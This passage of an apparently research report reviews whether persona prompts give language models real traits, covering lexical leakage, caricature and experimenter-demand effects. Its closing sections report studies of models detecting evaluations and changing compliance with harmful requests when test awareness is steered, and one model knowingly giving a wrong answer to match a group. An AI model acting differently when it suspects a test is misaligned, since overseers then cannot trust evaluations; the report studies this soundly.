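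The difference may come from how well the rewriting worked. The models' F1 for recognising an item's purpose fell from .85 to .68 on the BFI-44, but only from .70 to .63 on the PVQ-40. An embedding program's accuracy at matching items to traits or values did not show this gap, falling by similar amounts on both questionnaires, from .773 to .477 on the BFI-44 and from .775 to .425 on the PVQ-40. Experimenters who want to know whether a model can recognise a cue should therefore test a model and not rely on embeddings alone.

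On the rewritten BFI-44, the answers of four of the eight models still grouped by trait more than expected by chance. This may be due to the cues that remained, since the models could still recognise many of the items, or to something more like a trait.

Song and colleagues also tested four of the models in their versions from before instruction tuning. Tuning raised average eta-squared from .417 to .613 on the original PVQ-40 but barely changed it on the rewritten items (.453 before, .447 after). This is what one would expect if tuning teaches models to act on cues they can recognise. However, four pairs of models are too few to reach statistical significance on the test used, and the BFI-44 showed no consistent pattern.

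### Personas that change the questionnaire but not the replies

Song and colleagues used persona prompts only in their final experiment, which tested seven models with eight demographic personas. Each prompt stated a persona, such as "You are 80 years old or older", and then asked the model to think, behave and talk accordingly. The researchers compared the resulting shifts in values with differences between groups in the European Social Survey, which had 37,398 usable respondents. They measured the match by cosine similarity, where 1 means that the persona shifted the ten values in the same proportions as the survey differences and 0 means no relation.

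On the questionnaires, the personas looked fairly realistic. The average cosine was .60 for the PVQ-40 and .47 for the PVQ-21, but −.03 for the probabilities of realistic replies. Individual values moved in the human direction in 62 of 80 cases on the PVQ-40, but in the replies they did so in 40 of 80, the number expected by chance.

The personas changed the replies, but not always towards the values of the group they named. The cosine was +.62 for the female persona and −.59 for the male one. Because the survey sample consists of men and women, the two groups differ from the overall average in opposite directions, so the male persona's negative cosine means that it also moved the replies towards women's values. The left-wing and right-wing personas similarly both moved the replies roughly towards left-wing values. Part of the effect may come from having any persona at all.

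The leakage here differs from that in "You are warm and cooperative" because "80 years old" doesn't name a value. But an item about keeping up customs is obviously about tradition, so the model can give the answer people expect from an 80-year-old. A realistic query offers no such hint. The result fits the instruction view, although a model acting out a stereotype of old age could also produce it. The result also concerns demographic groups, and a persona that describes a trait might carry over to replies better.

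The reply measure could hide a real tendency, because the probability of a fixed text depends heavily on its length and phrasing. Song and colleagues found that correcting for length did not close the gap between questionnaires and replies. They also checked whether the replies could reveal values at all, using ratings from people whose answers had not been used to label the replies. Eta-squared for these ratings was .084, against .023 by chance, while the models' probabilities stayed at chance. The replies do carry some information about values, but even human ratings show only weak structure, so nobody should expect the replies to match the .5 or so found on questionnaires.

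### Masking words

Deleting words from a text is another way to find out what a model depends on. Harbison and Goel (2026), in *LEX-EC*, tested models that label a writer's personality. They kept function words and words for emotions and styles of thinking, and replaced nearly everything else with an underscore. In 226 students' introductions, the correlation between GPT-4o-mini's extraversion labels and the students' questionnaire results fell from .226 to .062. When GPT-5.4-mini labelled 2,468 essays, the correlation for conscientiousness fell from .220 to .121, while the one for agreeableness barely changed (.151 to .150).

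These models inferred personality from text rather than adopting it, so the study does not test persona prompts directly. But it shows that dependence on content words varies by trait and type of text, which is a reason to check each persona separately. Masking also makes text unnatural, which may account for some of the decline. Researchers working on personas have instead removed action words while keeping the sentences natural, or removed the part of a steering vector (a direction added to the model's internal activations) that comes from wording.

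### Is the overlap a flaw or part of the trait?

The first objection is that an item about agreeableness should look like one, because an item that nobody could connect with the trait would probably be a bad item. Test designers check for this. *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (2025) describes experts rating how well each item of two Big Five questionnaires matches the five traits.

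Overlap in meaning also predicts how people answer. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl describe earlier research in which the similarity between questions explained 60–86% of the variance in human answers to a leadership questionnaire. If being able to predict answers from wording ruled out a real attitude, it would also rule out many human attitudes.

This objection is right about the questionnaires, since an item can be transparent and still be a good item for people, and Song and colleagues' results do not show otherwise. But when the persona and the outcome share the same content, the experiment cannot show whether the model has become agreeable or has matched two descriptions of agreeableness. Changing to a different questionnaire does not help much. Amidei and colleagues gave their characters a second one, and extraversion scores on the two correlated between .94 and .99. However, the second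 questionnaire asks whether the character is "talkative" and "outgoing, sociable", and the answers to both follow from a description of someone who enjoys connecting with people.

The experimenter can fix this by keeping the trait's wording in the persona and out of the outcome measure. For example, the persona can say "cooperative" if the outcome is how an agent divides credit for a shared report and no option uses that word or an obvious synonym.

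Leakage also shouldn't include every connection in meaning, because any correct inference from a trait to an action would then count as leakage, and no result could support the trait view. Qiu's experiment is a borderline case. Giving models only the name of a Myers-Briggs type changed how often they cooperated, even though the name contains no word for the action. A defender of the instruction view can reply that the name is associated with familiar descriptions that do contain such words. That may be true, but the model would then be using information learned in training about a kind of person, which is very different from obeying a sentence in the persona text.

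The second objection concerns the rewriting. "Has a forgiving nature" became "meets a friend for coffee a week after that friend let them down badly", which is much narrower. A forgiving person might live in another city or dislike coffee. Circumstances unrelated to the trait affect answers to narrow items more, so answers could group less neatly by trait even in people, and eta-squared would fall even if wording cues had no effect.

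Two of Song and colleagues' results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. First, rewriting the items raised their average correlation with the realistic replies from .264 to .462 for the Big Five and from .312 to .421 for values. If the items had only become noisier, the correlations should have fallen. Second, the original and rewritten versions correlated .72 for values, about as well as the PVQ-40 does with its short form. The correlation for the Big Five was .65, compared with .77 between the long and short forms, so rewriting may have somewhat changed what those items measure.

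Song and colleagues tested the rewritten items only on models, so the study lacks a human control. If people's answers to the rewritten BFI-44 still grouped by trait about as well as before, the drop in the models would be due to the lost cues. If people's eta-squared also fell by half, the rewriting would have damaged the questionnaire.

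## The view that the model plays a stereotype

A persona can change behaviour that its text never mentions. In *CoMPosT* (2023), Cheng, Piccardi and Yang had GPT-4 write forum comments about computers and electronics. The model wrote about the topic when the prompt attributed the comment to "a person", but mainly about identity when the prompt attributed it to a nonbinary person.

On the stereotype view, the model uses the persona text to work out which kind of person to portray, then fills in the rest from stereotypes of such people. For example, a persona described only as warm might also apologise constantly and give in during every argument.

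Researchers can distinguish the stereotype view from the trait view by comparing the model's behaviour with that of real people. Agreeableness has a modest effect on most human choices, and two equally agreeable people often choose differently. In a stereotype, the effect is large and everyone of the same type behaves alike. Under both views, a persona affects behaviour that its description doesn't mention, so the range of behaviour affected can't distinguish them.

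### What makes a portrayal a caricature

Cheng and colleagues took their definition of caricature from earlier writing on the subject. A caricature of a politician with large ears exaggerates the ears, which makes the politician easier to recognise. The definition has two components, which are individuation, meaning that an observer can tell the portrayal from a generic one, and exaggeration, meaning that the portrayal overstates the features that set the subject apart. A persona can individuate without exaggerating. For instance, conservatives and liberals disagree about taxes, so conservative and liberal personas should comment on taxes differently.

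The researchers measured both components in three steps, with 100 outputs for each combination of persona and topic.

1. Generate two comparison sets. One keeps the topic but replaces the persona with "person". The other keeps the persona but gives no topic, which shows what the model writes when it has only the persona to go on.
2. Measure individuation. Turn each output into an embedding and train a classifier on 80% of them to tell the persona's comments from the default person's. Its accuracy on the other 20% is the individuation score. If this is no better than the 50% expected by chance, the portrayal is not a caricature and the procedure stops.
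3. Measure exaggeration. Find the words that distinguish the two comparison sets, and average the embeddings of the persona words and of the topic words. Subtracting the topic average from the persona average gives a direction that runs from topic to persona. Then calculate the average cosine similarity, c, between the outputs and this direction.

The final score places the comments between the two comparison sets:

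exaggeration = (c of the comments − c with topic only) / (c with persona only − c with topic only)

A score of 0 means the comments are as topical as the default person's, and a score of 1 means they read as if the model had received no topic. If the three similarities were .40, .10 and .50 (invented figures), the score would be .30/.40, or .75.

The classifier could distinguish every persona from the default. Exaggeration in the forum comments was highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and for broad topics such as health. It fell as topics became more specific.

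Both ends of this scale come from the model, so a high score shows that the text reflects the persona at the expense of the topic, but not that the effect is larger than in people. A low score doesn't rule out a stereotype. The woman persona scored low, although GPT-4's comments for it included domestic clichés such as delight at a new vacuum cleaner. The method also needs free text, so an experimenter can't apply it directly to a choice between "cooperate" and "defect".

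### Signs of caricature in comparisons with people

If a model is caricaturing people, its persona effects should be larger than those found in people, and simulated people of the same type should vary too little. Answers should also cluster at the ends of the scale, and traits should correlate too strongly. Researchers have looked for these signs by comparing models with people, mostly using personas based on demographics and values rather than on the Big Five alone.

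Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built personas for 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey. Each persona listed 31 of the participant's own answers, including age, country and 21 personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions that the same people had answered. The researchers measured how much variation the persona produced, relative to all the variation in people's answers:

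persona-driven variation = R² × (variance of the model's answers / variance of people's answers)

Here R² is the share of the model's own variation that the persona predicts. It was .617 for Gemini and .468 for GPT-5-mini, compared with .192 for the people. The same facts therefore predicted 3.2 times as large a share of the variation in Gemini as in people, and 2.4 times as large a share in GPT-5-mini.

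A model that always gave the average answer of people with a given profile would also score about .192, so averaging can't explain the excess. Suchecki and Florès also report, for each question, how steeply Gemini's answers rise with that human average. These slopes imply that only about half of Gemini's .617 is an exaggerated version of the human pattern. The rest comes from differences between personas that people with those profiles do not show.

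Lexical leakage may account for part of this. One of the largest excesses was on whether children should learn obedience, where persona-driven variation was 1.217 in GPT-5-mini and .228 in people. Two-thirds of the model's figure came from a single persona line about following rules and doing what one is told. The instruction view explains that result equally well. It is a weaker explanation of Gemini's answers on whether most people can be trusted (1.213, against .172 in people), because no line in the persona mentions trust. On interest in politics, however, personas produced less variation in the models than in people, because both models described nearly everyone as "quite interested".

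Simulated people with the same persona varied too little. The persona left .808 of the variation among real people unexplained, but only .255 of the variation among Gemini's simulated people and .147 among GPT-5-mini's. Asking GPT-5-mini the same question repeatedly produced only 12% as much variation as the persona left unexplained among real people.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used much richer personas, each containing one person's answers to more than 500 questions. The models' answers still had a smaller standard deviation than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes, but this looks less like caricature. On a scale from 0 to 1, the personas' answers differed by .175 on average from those of a model with no persona, and by .252 from those of the actual people. The personas had moved the model too little from its default, which in Cheng and colleagues'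 terms is weak individuation. Low variation can therefore mean that a persona has had little effect on the model's answers.

Peng and colleagues also found that full personas answered much like personas with demographics only (a difference of .132), which they interpret as stereotyping. This is weaker evidence, because one would expect the same model to answer similarly when both prompts contain the same demographics.

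Evidence on extreme answers is mixed. GPT-5 never cooperated when Sakai and colleagues set its agreeableness to the minimum, but Kocielnik and colleagues found no floor or ceiling effects in their models' Big Five self-reports. In the same study, 45.8% of sycophancy results were at the floor and 54.2% at the ceiling, but this may be because the task had only two outcomes. In Suchecki and Florès's data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's, though not necessarily extreme. The most common option made up about 46% of the models' answers to a question and 30% of people's.

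Support for excessive correlation is stronger. Suchecki and Florès calculated how many independent patterns describe the answers to all 15 questions, using the eigenvalues λ of the correlation matrix:

number of patterns = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The effective number of independent questions would be 15 if no two questions were correlated and 1 if all of them moved together. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) argues that evaluators should treat such unusually clean structure as a failure.

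The direction of the error depends on the subject, though. In Singaporean data, *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that simulated people overstated the links among moral attitudes and understated those among attitudes to immigration, with the larger error on immigration. Rating habits can also distort correlations. Of the 56 models in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), five gave the same number to every item, including items with opposite meanings.

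### Agreeable models in two classic experiments

In *Assessing Social Alignment*, Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024) tested personality prompts in two experiments for which human personality data exist. The prompts used Serapio-García and colleagues' adjectives and intensity levels, and the models reported the prompted traits on a questionnaire.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Seven models played the second role, 50 times for each combination of offer and trait level. In people, agreeableness and openness are both associated with accepting unfair offers. All seven models accepted more often when prompted to be more agreeable, but less often when prompted to be more open. Except in GPT-4, neither effect grew steadily with the prompted trait level.

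In the Milgram experiment, an experimenter orders a "teacher" to punish a "learner" with increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks are fake, but the teacher doesn't know that. Three models wrote the teacher's part in a story, 50 times per persona. People who are more agreeable or more conscientious give stronger shocks. In the models' stories, more agreeable personas gave weaker shocks, and conscientiousness made no significant difference. The table gives the average stage at which the teacher stopped.

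| Model | No persona | Least agreeable | Most agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 33.9 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.4 | 35.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.6 | 27.1 | 15.4 |

In GPT-4o, the gap between the two personas was about three and a half times the standard deviation without a persona. It stayed about as large when the researchers reworded the introduction.

Zakazov and colleagues suggest that agreeableness determined how "good" or "evil" the teacher was. The most agreeable teachers apologised and worried about the learner. This fits a stereotype, since the nice character in a story refuses to hurt anyone, while a real agreeable person may also find it hard to defy the experimenter. But the adjectives for agreeableness include both "kind", which favours stopping, and "cooperative", which favours continuing, and a model following the instruction to be "extremely kind" would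 stop too. The openness result is harder to explain as following instructions, because describing someone as curious and imaginative isn't an instruction to turn down $2.

The Milgram result may not carry over to agents, because the model was told to write a story about a character called "The Teacher", which encouraged it to play a part. Safety training may also have contributed to the result. A later version of GPT-4o was less violent overall and reacted more strongly to the agreeable persona.

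### Whether milder wording would help

Defenders of the trait view can reply that models produce caricatures because researchers prompt them with extreme descriptions. Almost nobody is "extremely cooperative", so experimenters should, on this view, use milder words or adjust the trait level until the effect matches the one in humans. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026), a study of dispute resolution, takes a step toward this by sampling the models' personality profiles from the distribution found in its human participants.

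*Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) reports correlations close to 1 between prompted trait levels and questionnaire scores. These correlations don't establish calibration, because a correlation can be close to 1 even when the effect is three times too large.

Other results suggest that milder wording is not enough. Suchecki and Florès's personas contained only people's own answers, such as "somewhat like me", and the personas' effects were still too large. Moderate descriptions also affect models differently. In *Stable Personas* (2026), observers' ratings of moderate-intensity personas averaged 10.0 for Claude and 18.6 for GPT-5.1, so an experimenter would have to calibrate each model separately. And if an effect runs in the wrong direction, as the effect of openness did in the ultimatum game, weakening it only makes the error smaller.

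When Suchecki and Florès deleted the three most influential lines for each question, persona-driven variation in GPT-5-mini fell from .427 to .230, close to the human level. But the remaining 28 lines accounted for more variation than before (.230 instead of .184), so the model had partly made up for the missing cues by relying more on others.

Researchers disagree about whether adding detail to a persona helps. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that more detailed and realistic profiles bring the distribution of personality scores closer to human norms. Bhattacharyya and Singla (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that richer personas made simulated individuals harder to tell apart. Both findings can be true, because a population can have a realistic spread of questionnaire scores while its members behave too much alike in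 other tasks.

Training on human data may reproduce human trait patterns better than any prompt wording. In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on dialogues written with the help of a generator trained on people's Facebook posts. The models' trait correlations were closer to human ones than those produced by prompting. In *Beyond Persona Prompting*, Milano and Marocco (2026) trained small additions to two models on questionnaire answers from 15,775 people, which roughly doubled the match with human factor structure on new items. If such gains extended to behaviour, they would show that exaggeration comes from persona prompts rather than from a limit on what models can simulate.

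### Whether a coherent stereotype is enough

Another reply starts from the premise that the model is playing a part. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses the persona selection model, a theory that language models learn in training to infer which character suits the context and to write as that character would. On this theory, the helpful assistant that answers when there is no persona prompt is a character too. If all of a model's behaviour is a performance, calling a persona a performance does not show that it lacks a trait.

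This is a good argument when the model is an agent. A company may not mind that its refund agent is kinder than any human employee, as long as the kindness is predictable. The portrayal could even meet this report's definition of a trait effect if it didn't change unrelated choices. But the argument doesn't help researchers who use models in place of human subjects. If agreeable people give stronger shocks and agreeable models refuse, the researchers will get the wrong answer about people even if the model's character is coherent.

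A stereotype can also contain accurate information. In Suchecki and Florès, the models' answers correlated .59 and .55 with the average answer expected from people with the same profile, while individual people's answers correlated only .44 with that average. The models' correlations with the person behind each persona were much lower, at .28 and .26. A simulation can therefore be useful for comparing broad groups but poor at representing individuals.

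### The result that would decide

To tell a caricature from a trait of realistic size, an experimenter could give people and models the same task, with the models' trait levels drawn from the people's scores. The main comparison is how much behaviour changes for each standard deviation of the trait:

amplification = change in models / change in people

Suppose people who are one standard deviation more agreeable cooperate 4 percentage points more often. If the same increase in agreeableness makes the models cooperate 5 points more often, amplification (the models' change divided by people's) is 1.25, which is close to realistic. If they cooperate 30 points more often, it is 7.5, and the persona is a caricature. A negative value means the models changed in the opposite direction from people.

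The experimenter should also compare personas with people on the variation among individuals with the same trait level and on the correlations between traits. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) counts departures from human correlations in either direction as errors. Amplification near 1 with almost no variation at each level would mean the model had learned the average effect of the trait but could not stand in for individual people. The human effect is usually small, so comparing the model's effect with it requires many human participants. With too few, the human estimate could be close to zero by chance, and even a realistic persona would look like a caricature.

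## The view that the model responds to being in an experiment

The instruction and stereotype views both attribute the model's behavior to the persona text. The fourth explanation attributes it to the whole prompt, which may resemble a psychology study closely enough that the model produces the result such studies usually report.

### Demand effects in people

Psychologists first met this problem in people. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) called all the cues that convey an experiment's hypothesis to its subjects "demand characteristics". These cues include rumours about the study, the look of the laboratory and the procedure itself. For example, someone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can guess that the experimenter expects a change. Orne argued that volunteers usually want the study to succeed, so they try to be "good subjects"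 and confirm the hypothesis, largely without realising it.

In one of Orne's experiments, people spent four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group had a red panic button and the other trappings of a sensory deprivation study. The other group had no button and was told it was the control group for such a study. The groups differed in the direction the researchers had predicted on 13 of 14 measures, although neither group had undergone any sensory deprivation.

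Economists call the resulting change in behaviour a demand effect. Zizzo (2009), in *Experimenter demand effects in economic experiments*, attributes it to cues about what behaviour is appropriate. Zizzo notes that the effect can be social, when a subject feels pressure to please the experimenter, or purely cognitive, when the subject infers from the cues what the task calls for. A language model could show the cognitive kind even if it feels no such pressure.

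Demand biases a comparison only if it differs between the two conditions. As de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) show in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, the measured effect is a sum, which for a persona experiment would be:

measured effect = true effect + demand with the persona − demand without it

The two demand terms probably don't cancel, because the persona sentence is itself a clue to what the experimenter expects. They would cancel if the game alone raised cooperation by ten points with or without a persona. According to Zizzo, demand is usually a problem only when it pushes in the direction the hypothesis predicts, as a friendly persona before a cooperation game would.

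### Bounding demand by stating the hypothesis

Nobody can observe demand directly, so de Quidt and colleagues create some on purpose. They tell some participants that they expect people who see these instructions to give, work or invest more than they normally would, and tell others that they expect less. They assume that the choice people would make without any demand lies between the averages of these two groups. If "high" and "low" stand for those averages, the true effect of a persona lies between two limits:

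lower limit = low with the persona − high without it

upper limit = high with the persona − low without it

Suppose a model with the warm persona cooperates in 80 of 100 games when the experimenter expects little cooperation, and in 90 when the experimenter expects a lot. Without the persona, it cooperates in 45 and 60 games. The persona's true effect is then between 80 − 60 = 20 and 90 − 45 = 45 games, so demand can't explain all of the difference between the model's behavior with and without the persona.

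De Quidt and colleagues tried this on eleven common tasks with about 19,000 people. Stating an expectation separated the two groups by only 0.13 standard deviations on average. A stronger wording, which began "You will do us a favor if you", separated them by 0.6. In a further experiment, people made the same choice twice, with the strong wording added the second time. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% stayed where they were and 5% moved the other way. The researchers conclude that demand effects in typical human experiments are probably modest, though people respond to a clear enough signal.

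### What changes when the subject has read the studies

Some of Orne's cues are absent when the subject is a language model. As *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) points out, each session through a programming interface starts with no memory of earlier ones, so the model can't compare conditions or hear about the study from earlier subjects. An experimenter can also easily run what Orne called a pre-experimental inquiry, showing the materials to a fresh subject and asking what result the experimenter expects. Orne held that if these guesses matched the real subjects' behaviour, a demand explanation was plausible but not proven. The same caution applies to models, because a model that knows how warm people behave will predict cooperation whether or not demand affects its own play.

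Prior knowledge, which Orne also counted as a cue, matters much more with language models. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) had eight models play a little-known game 1,000 times each. Each of two players asks for 11 to 20 shekels and receives that amount, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. People typically ask for 17, which takes three steps of outguessing (20, 19, 18, 17). All the models except GPT-3.5 tended to ask for 20 or 19. But earlier studies had found that models reasoned at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest game, a famous test of the same kind of reasoning.

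The models could recite the rules of the classic games but not those of the little-known one, which suggests that some of their human-like results came from memory. The evidence is indirect, because the games differ in more than fame. The answers also date from early 2024, and newer models may be able to recite the little-known game's rules too. But the prisoner's dilemma is one of the most widely described games, so human-like results in a persona experiment that uses it may also come from memory.

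Knowledge of the literature also undermines the bounding method. De Quidt and colleagues model a participant who weighs the stated expectation against a guess of their own. Let g be how informative the participant takes that guess to be, and s how informative they take the statement to be, each from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (certain). If the two point in opposite directions, the participant's remaining belief in the original guess is:

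belief = (g − s) / (1 − g × s)

The limits are valid only if the statement is at least as informative as the guess, so that this number is zero or negative. With g = .5 and s = .8 it is −.5, and the participant now believes the statement. A model that has read many similar studies might have a g of .95, which gives .63. It would still lean towards its original guess, and the experimenter's limits could miss the true effect. A stronger statement raises s, but "you will do us a favor" is a request, and developers train models to carry out requests. If the model obeyed it, the limits would run from almost no cooperation to almost complete cooperation and rule out few possible results.

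### Naming the experiment

A more direct approach is to vary whether the prompt reveals the experiment. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, does this in PsyAgentBench, a set of classic psychology experiments adapted for language models. A "named" prompt identifies the experiment, while a "blind" prompt presents the same task as routine work. Each task also has a textbook version and a version with invented content, such as matching strings of symbols instead of comparing lines.

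Bose crossed these conditions with three persona conditions. One persona is "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly", the other is "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others", and the third condition has no persona. The released data contain 41,904 trials.

The clearest result comes from Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. A participant judges which line matches a reference line after hearing several others give the same wrong answer, and about a third of people go along with the group. In Bose's version, five scripted participants answer before the model does. The table shows how often each model gave the group's wrong answer, in per cent.

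| Model | Content | Blind, no persona | Named, no persona | Named, agreeable persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Textbook | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Invented | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Textbook | 0.0 | 0.4 | 46.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Invented | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Textbook | 0.0 | 83.3 | 96.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Invented | 0.0 | 39.2 | 85.8 |

When the prompt gave no persona, naming the experiment raised conformity in gpt-oss-120B from 0% to 83.3% but had no effect on the two Llama models. When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it stated the correct answer and then overrode it to follow the group, so it had not misjudged the lines. Orne expected people to bias their answers in the opposite direction when a cue was too obvious, because they wanted to be honest. gpt-oss-120B did not do this, even though the prompt explicitly named the experiment.

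With Llama 3.3 70B, an experimenter who ran only the named textbook version would see conformity rise from 0.4% to 46.2% and might attribute the rise to agreeableness. On invented content, the same persona produced only 3.8% conformity. A general wish for harmony should have carried over to the new symbols, whereas knowledge of Asch's study need not have. The comparison is imperfect because the Llama models had error rates of up to 10% on the symbol task even without a group. Bose also reports the agreeable persona's conformity rates only for named prompts, so we can't tell what the persona would have done on its own.

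Bose ran the remaining experiments on gpt-oss-120B alone. In the framing experiment, people choose a sure option over a gamble more often when the outcomes are described as gains than as losses. The framing score is the difference between the shares of sure choices under the two descriptions. The anchoring score is 0 if the model ignores an arbitrary number when it makes an estimate and 1 if it repeats that number. The sunk-cost score is the increase in willingness to continue a failing project once money has gone into it. These are the scores without a persona.

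| Effect | People | Textbook, blind | Textbook, named | Invented, blind | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | about .50 | .020 | .619 | .019 | .787 |
| Anchoring | about .49 | .000 | .000 | .951 | 1.010 |
| Sunk cost | about .35 | .000 | .000 | .000 | .000 |

Naming the experiment produced the framing effect but not the sunk-cost or anchoring effects, so the model doesn't always supply the result that the named experiment is famous for. It may have relied on the information it had, since the sunk-cost tasks said that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, and the model knew the answers to the textbook anchoring tasks. But it also knew the right answer in the Asch task and gave the wrong one anyway. When the anchoring tasks used invented quantities, the anchor was the only information available, so repeating it may have been sensible.

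### How much of the persona effect depends on the name

The framing results seem to show that personas matter only when the model is told about the experiment. On the textbook version, the sceptical persona barely changed the blind score (from .020 to .037), but it moved the named score from .619 to −.319. The model behaved like the few people de Quidt and colleagues describe who do the opposite of what the experimenter wants.

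The model's choices changed a great deal, however, in a way the blind score does not show. Without a persona, the model nearly always took the sure option under both descriptions. With the sceptical persona, it did so only about half the time under both, so the difference between the two shares stayed near zero.

The reciprocity task gives stronger evidence that persona effects can occur even when the experiment isn't announced. A scripted peer either does the model a favour or doesn't, and then makes a demanding request. With the agreeable persona the model complied 100% of the time, and with the sceptical persona almost never. The persona's effect was so strong that the favour, which the task was meant to test, made no difference. Naming the experiment or changing the content made no difference either, so announcing the experiment can't have produced the persona effect.

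Bose warns that the persona wording overlaps with several of the outcomes, since "values group harmony" suggests conforming and "comfortable disagreeing with others" suggests not conforming. Bose therefore treats the results as effects of two particular sentences, not of agreeableness. The benchmark plan includes personas described through behaviour, but Bose has not yet run them.

Another result suggests that some persona effects don't depend on the trait. In a task about group favouritism, the model divides points between members of two arbitrary groups. It refused in 10.0% to 23.8% of trials without a persona, depending on the condition, and in no more than 4.4% with either of two opposite personas. Since both personas reduced refusals, having any identity may have made the model more willing to take part. A persona consisting only of a name would test this, but the study has no such control.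 The refusals also distort the favouritism scores, because each score covers only the trials in which the model agreed to answer.

Naming the study also changed refusals, raising them from 14.4% to 23.8% when the groups were based on real painters and lowering them from 19.4% to 10.0% when a coin flip had assigned people to made-up groups. Bose suggests that in the second case the name made it clear that the task was harmless.

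All the results except those from the Asch task come from one model, and each version of a task uses one fixed scenario. In the Asch task, naming the experiment was enough to have an effect in only one of three models. PsyAgentBench therefore shows that announcing an experiment can create a large effect, but not that it usually does.

### The name as an instruction

The named prompt tells the model that it is taking part in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. "Conformity" names the behaviour being measured, just as "cooperative" does in a persona. The model may be responding to that word, in which case the jump to 83.3% is lexical leakage from the label and has little to do with recognising an experiment. Bose accepts this as a possible alternative explanation.

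The framing result is harder to explain this way. The word "framing" doesn't indicate which option to choose. To reproduce the effect, the model must have learned that people tend to take the sure option when outcomes are described as gains and to gamble when they are described as losses. The framing result is therefore better evidence of a demand effect than the conformity result, though it comes from one model and one pair of scenarios.

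Bose proposes a test with wrong labels, for example calling the conformity task a study of anchoring. A model that follows the label should show the behaviour that matches it, while one that identifies the experiment from the task should still conform. A sunk-cost label would work better than an anchoring one, because the first wrong answer in the Asch task could serve as an anchor, and the model would then give the group's answer under either explanation.

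Removing the label "Asch conformity experiment" removes both the suggestive word "conformity" and the reference to a famous study. Another label that identifies the study without naming the behaviour would help separate their effects. The table shows what three explanations predict for the line task.

| Label | "Conformity" acts as an instruction | The model reproduces the named study's known result | Any announced experiment makes the model follow the group |
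|---|---|---|---|
| "Asch conformity experiment" | Conforms | Conforms | Conforms |
| "Asch's study of line lengths" | Does not conform | Conforms | Conforms |
| "Study of sunk costs" | Does not conform | Does not conform | Conforms |

The same labels would also be useful in a persona experiment. If a warm persona raised cooperation only under labels that mention cooperation, the experimenter would have to attribute the increase to the label as well as the persona.

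### Noticing a test that nobody has announced

A blind prompt leaves out the experiment's name, but the model may still work out that it is in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It scored the answers with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript gets a higher "evaluation" score than a randomly chosen real one (chance is .5). The models scored from .76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to .89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and the newest model in each commercial family did best.

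These models were answering a direct question, so the scores don't show how often a model would raise the question without being asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used internal activations instead of asking. In each of six open models, a simple classifier trained on these activations could tell evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUROC above .7. The activations therefore contain information about whether a prompt is an evaluation, though the model may not use it.

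Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, studied whether awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. They gave harmful requests to three models that write out their reasoning before they answer. On the main set of prompts, the reasoning mentioned a possible test in 12% to 23% of cases. They then altered the models' weights to make such reasoning more or less common, and counted how often the models carried out harmful tasks such as forging a transcript from a real university.

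Suspecting a test seems to make QwQ-32B more compliant with harmful requests and Qwen3-32B more careful. In QwQ-32B, compliance rose from 36.2% to 56.3% with more test awareness and fell to 28.8% with less. In Qwen3-32B, it barely changed with more awareness (20.1% to 22.2%) but doubled to 41.8% with less. The edits may have changed something besides awareness, and harmful requests are very different from cooperation games. Still, an experimenter can't assume that a model will behave better when it notices a test.

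The blind Asch trials are evidence against this view. All three models conformed in 0% of them, even though the textbook task is easy to recognise. Either the models didn't recognise it or recognition alone didn't change their answers. Making a persona task look like ordinary work is therefore worthwhile even if some models recognise it as an experiment, but hiding the design from a simulated subject has its own drawbacks.

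### Good impressions on questionnaires

Demand is easier to see in questionnaires, where people often give answers that make them look good, a tendency psychologists call socially desirable responding. In 2024, Salecha and colleagues found that models shifted towards socially desirable Big Five profiles when they detected they were being evaluated. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* describes such a shift in GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, with a larger bias in more recent models.

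Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how far models can shift while playing a persona. They gave nine models 50 personas with known Big Five profiles. Each model answered a questionnaire twice in each persona, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. The measure for each trait was:

effect size = average change in the score / standard deviation of the changes

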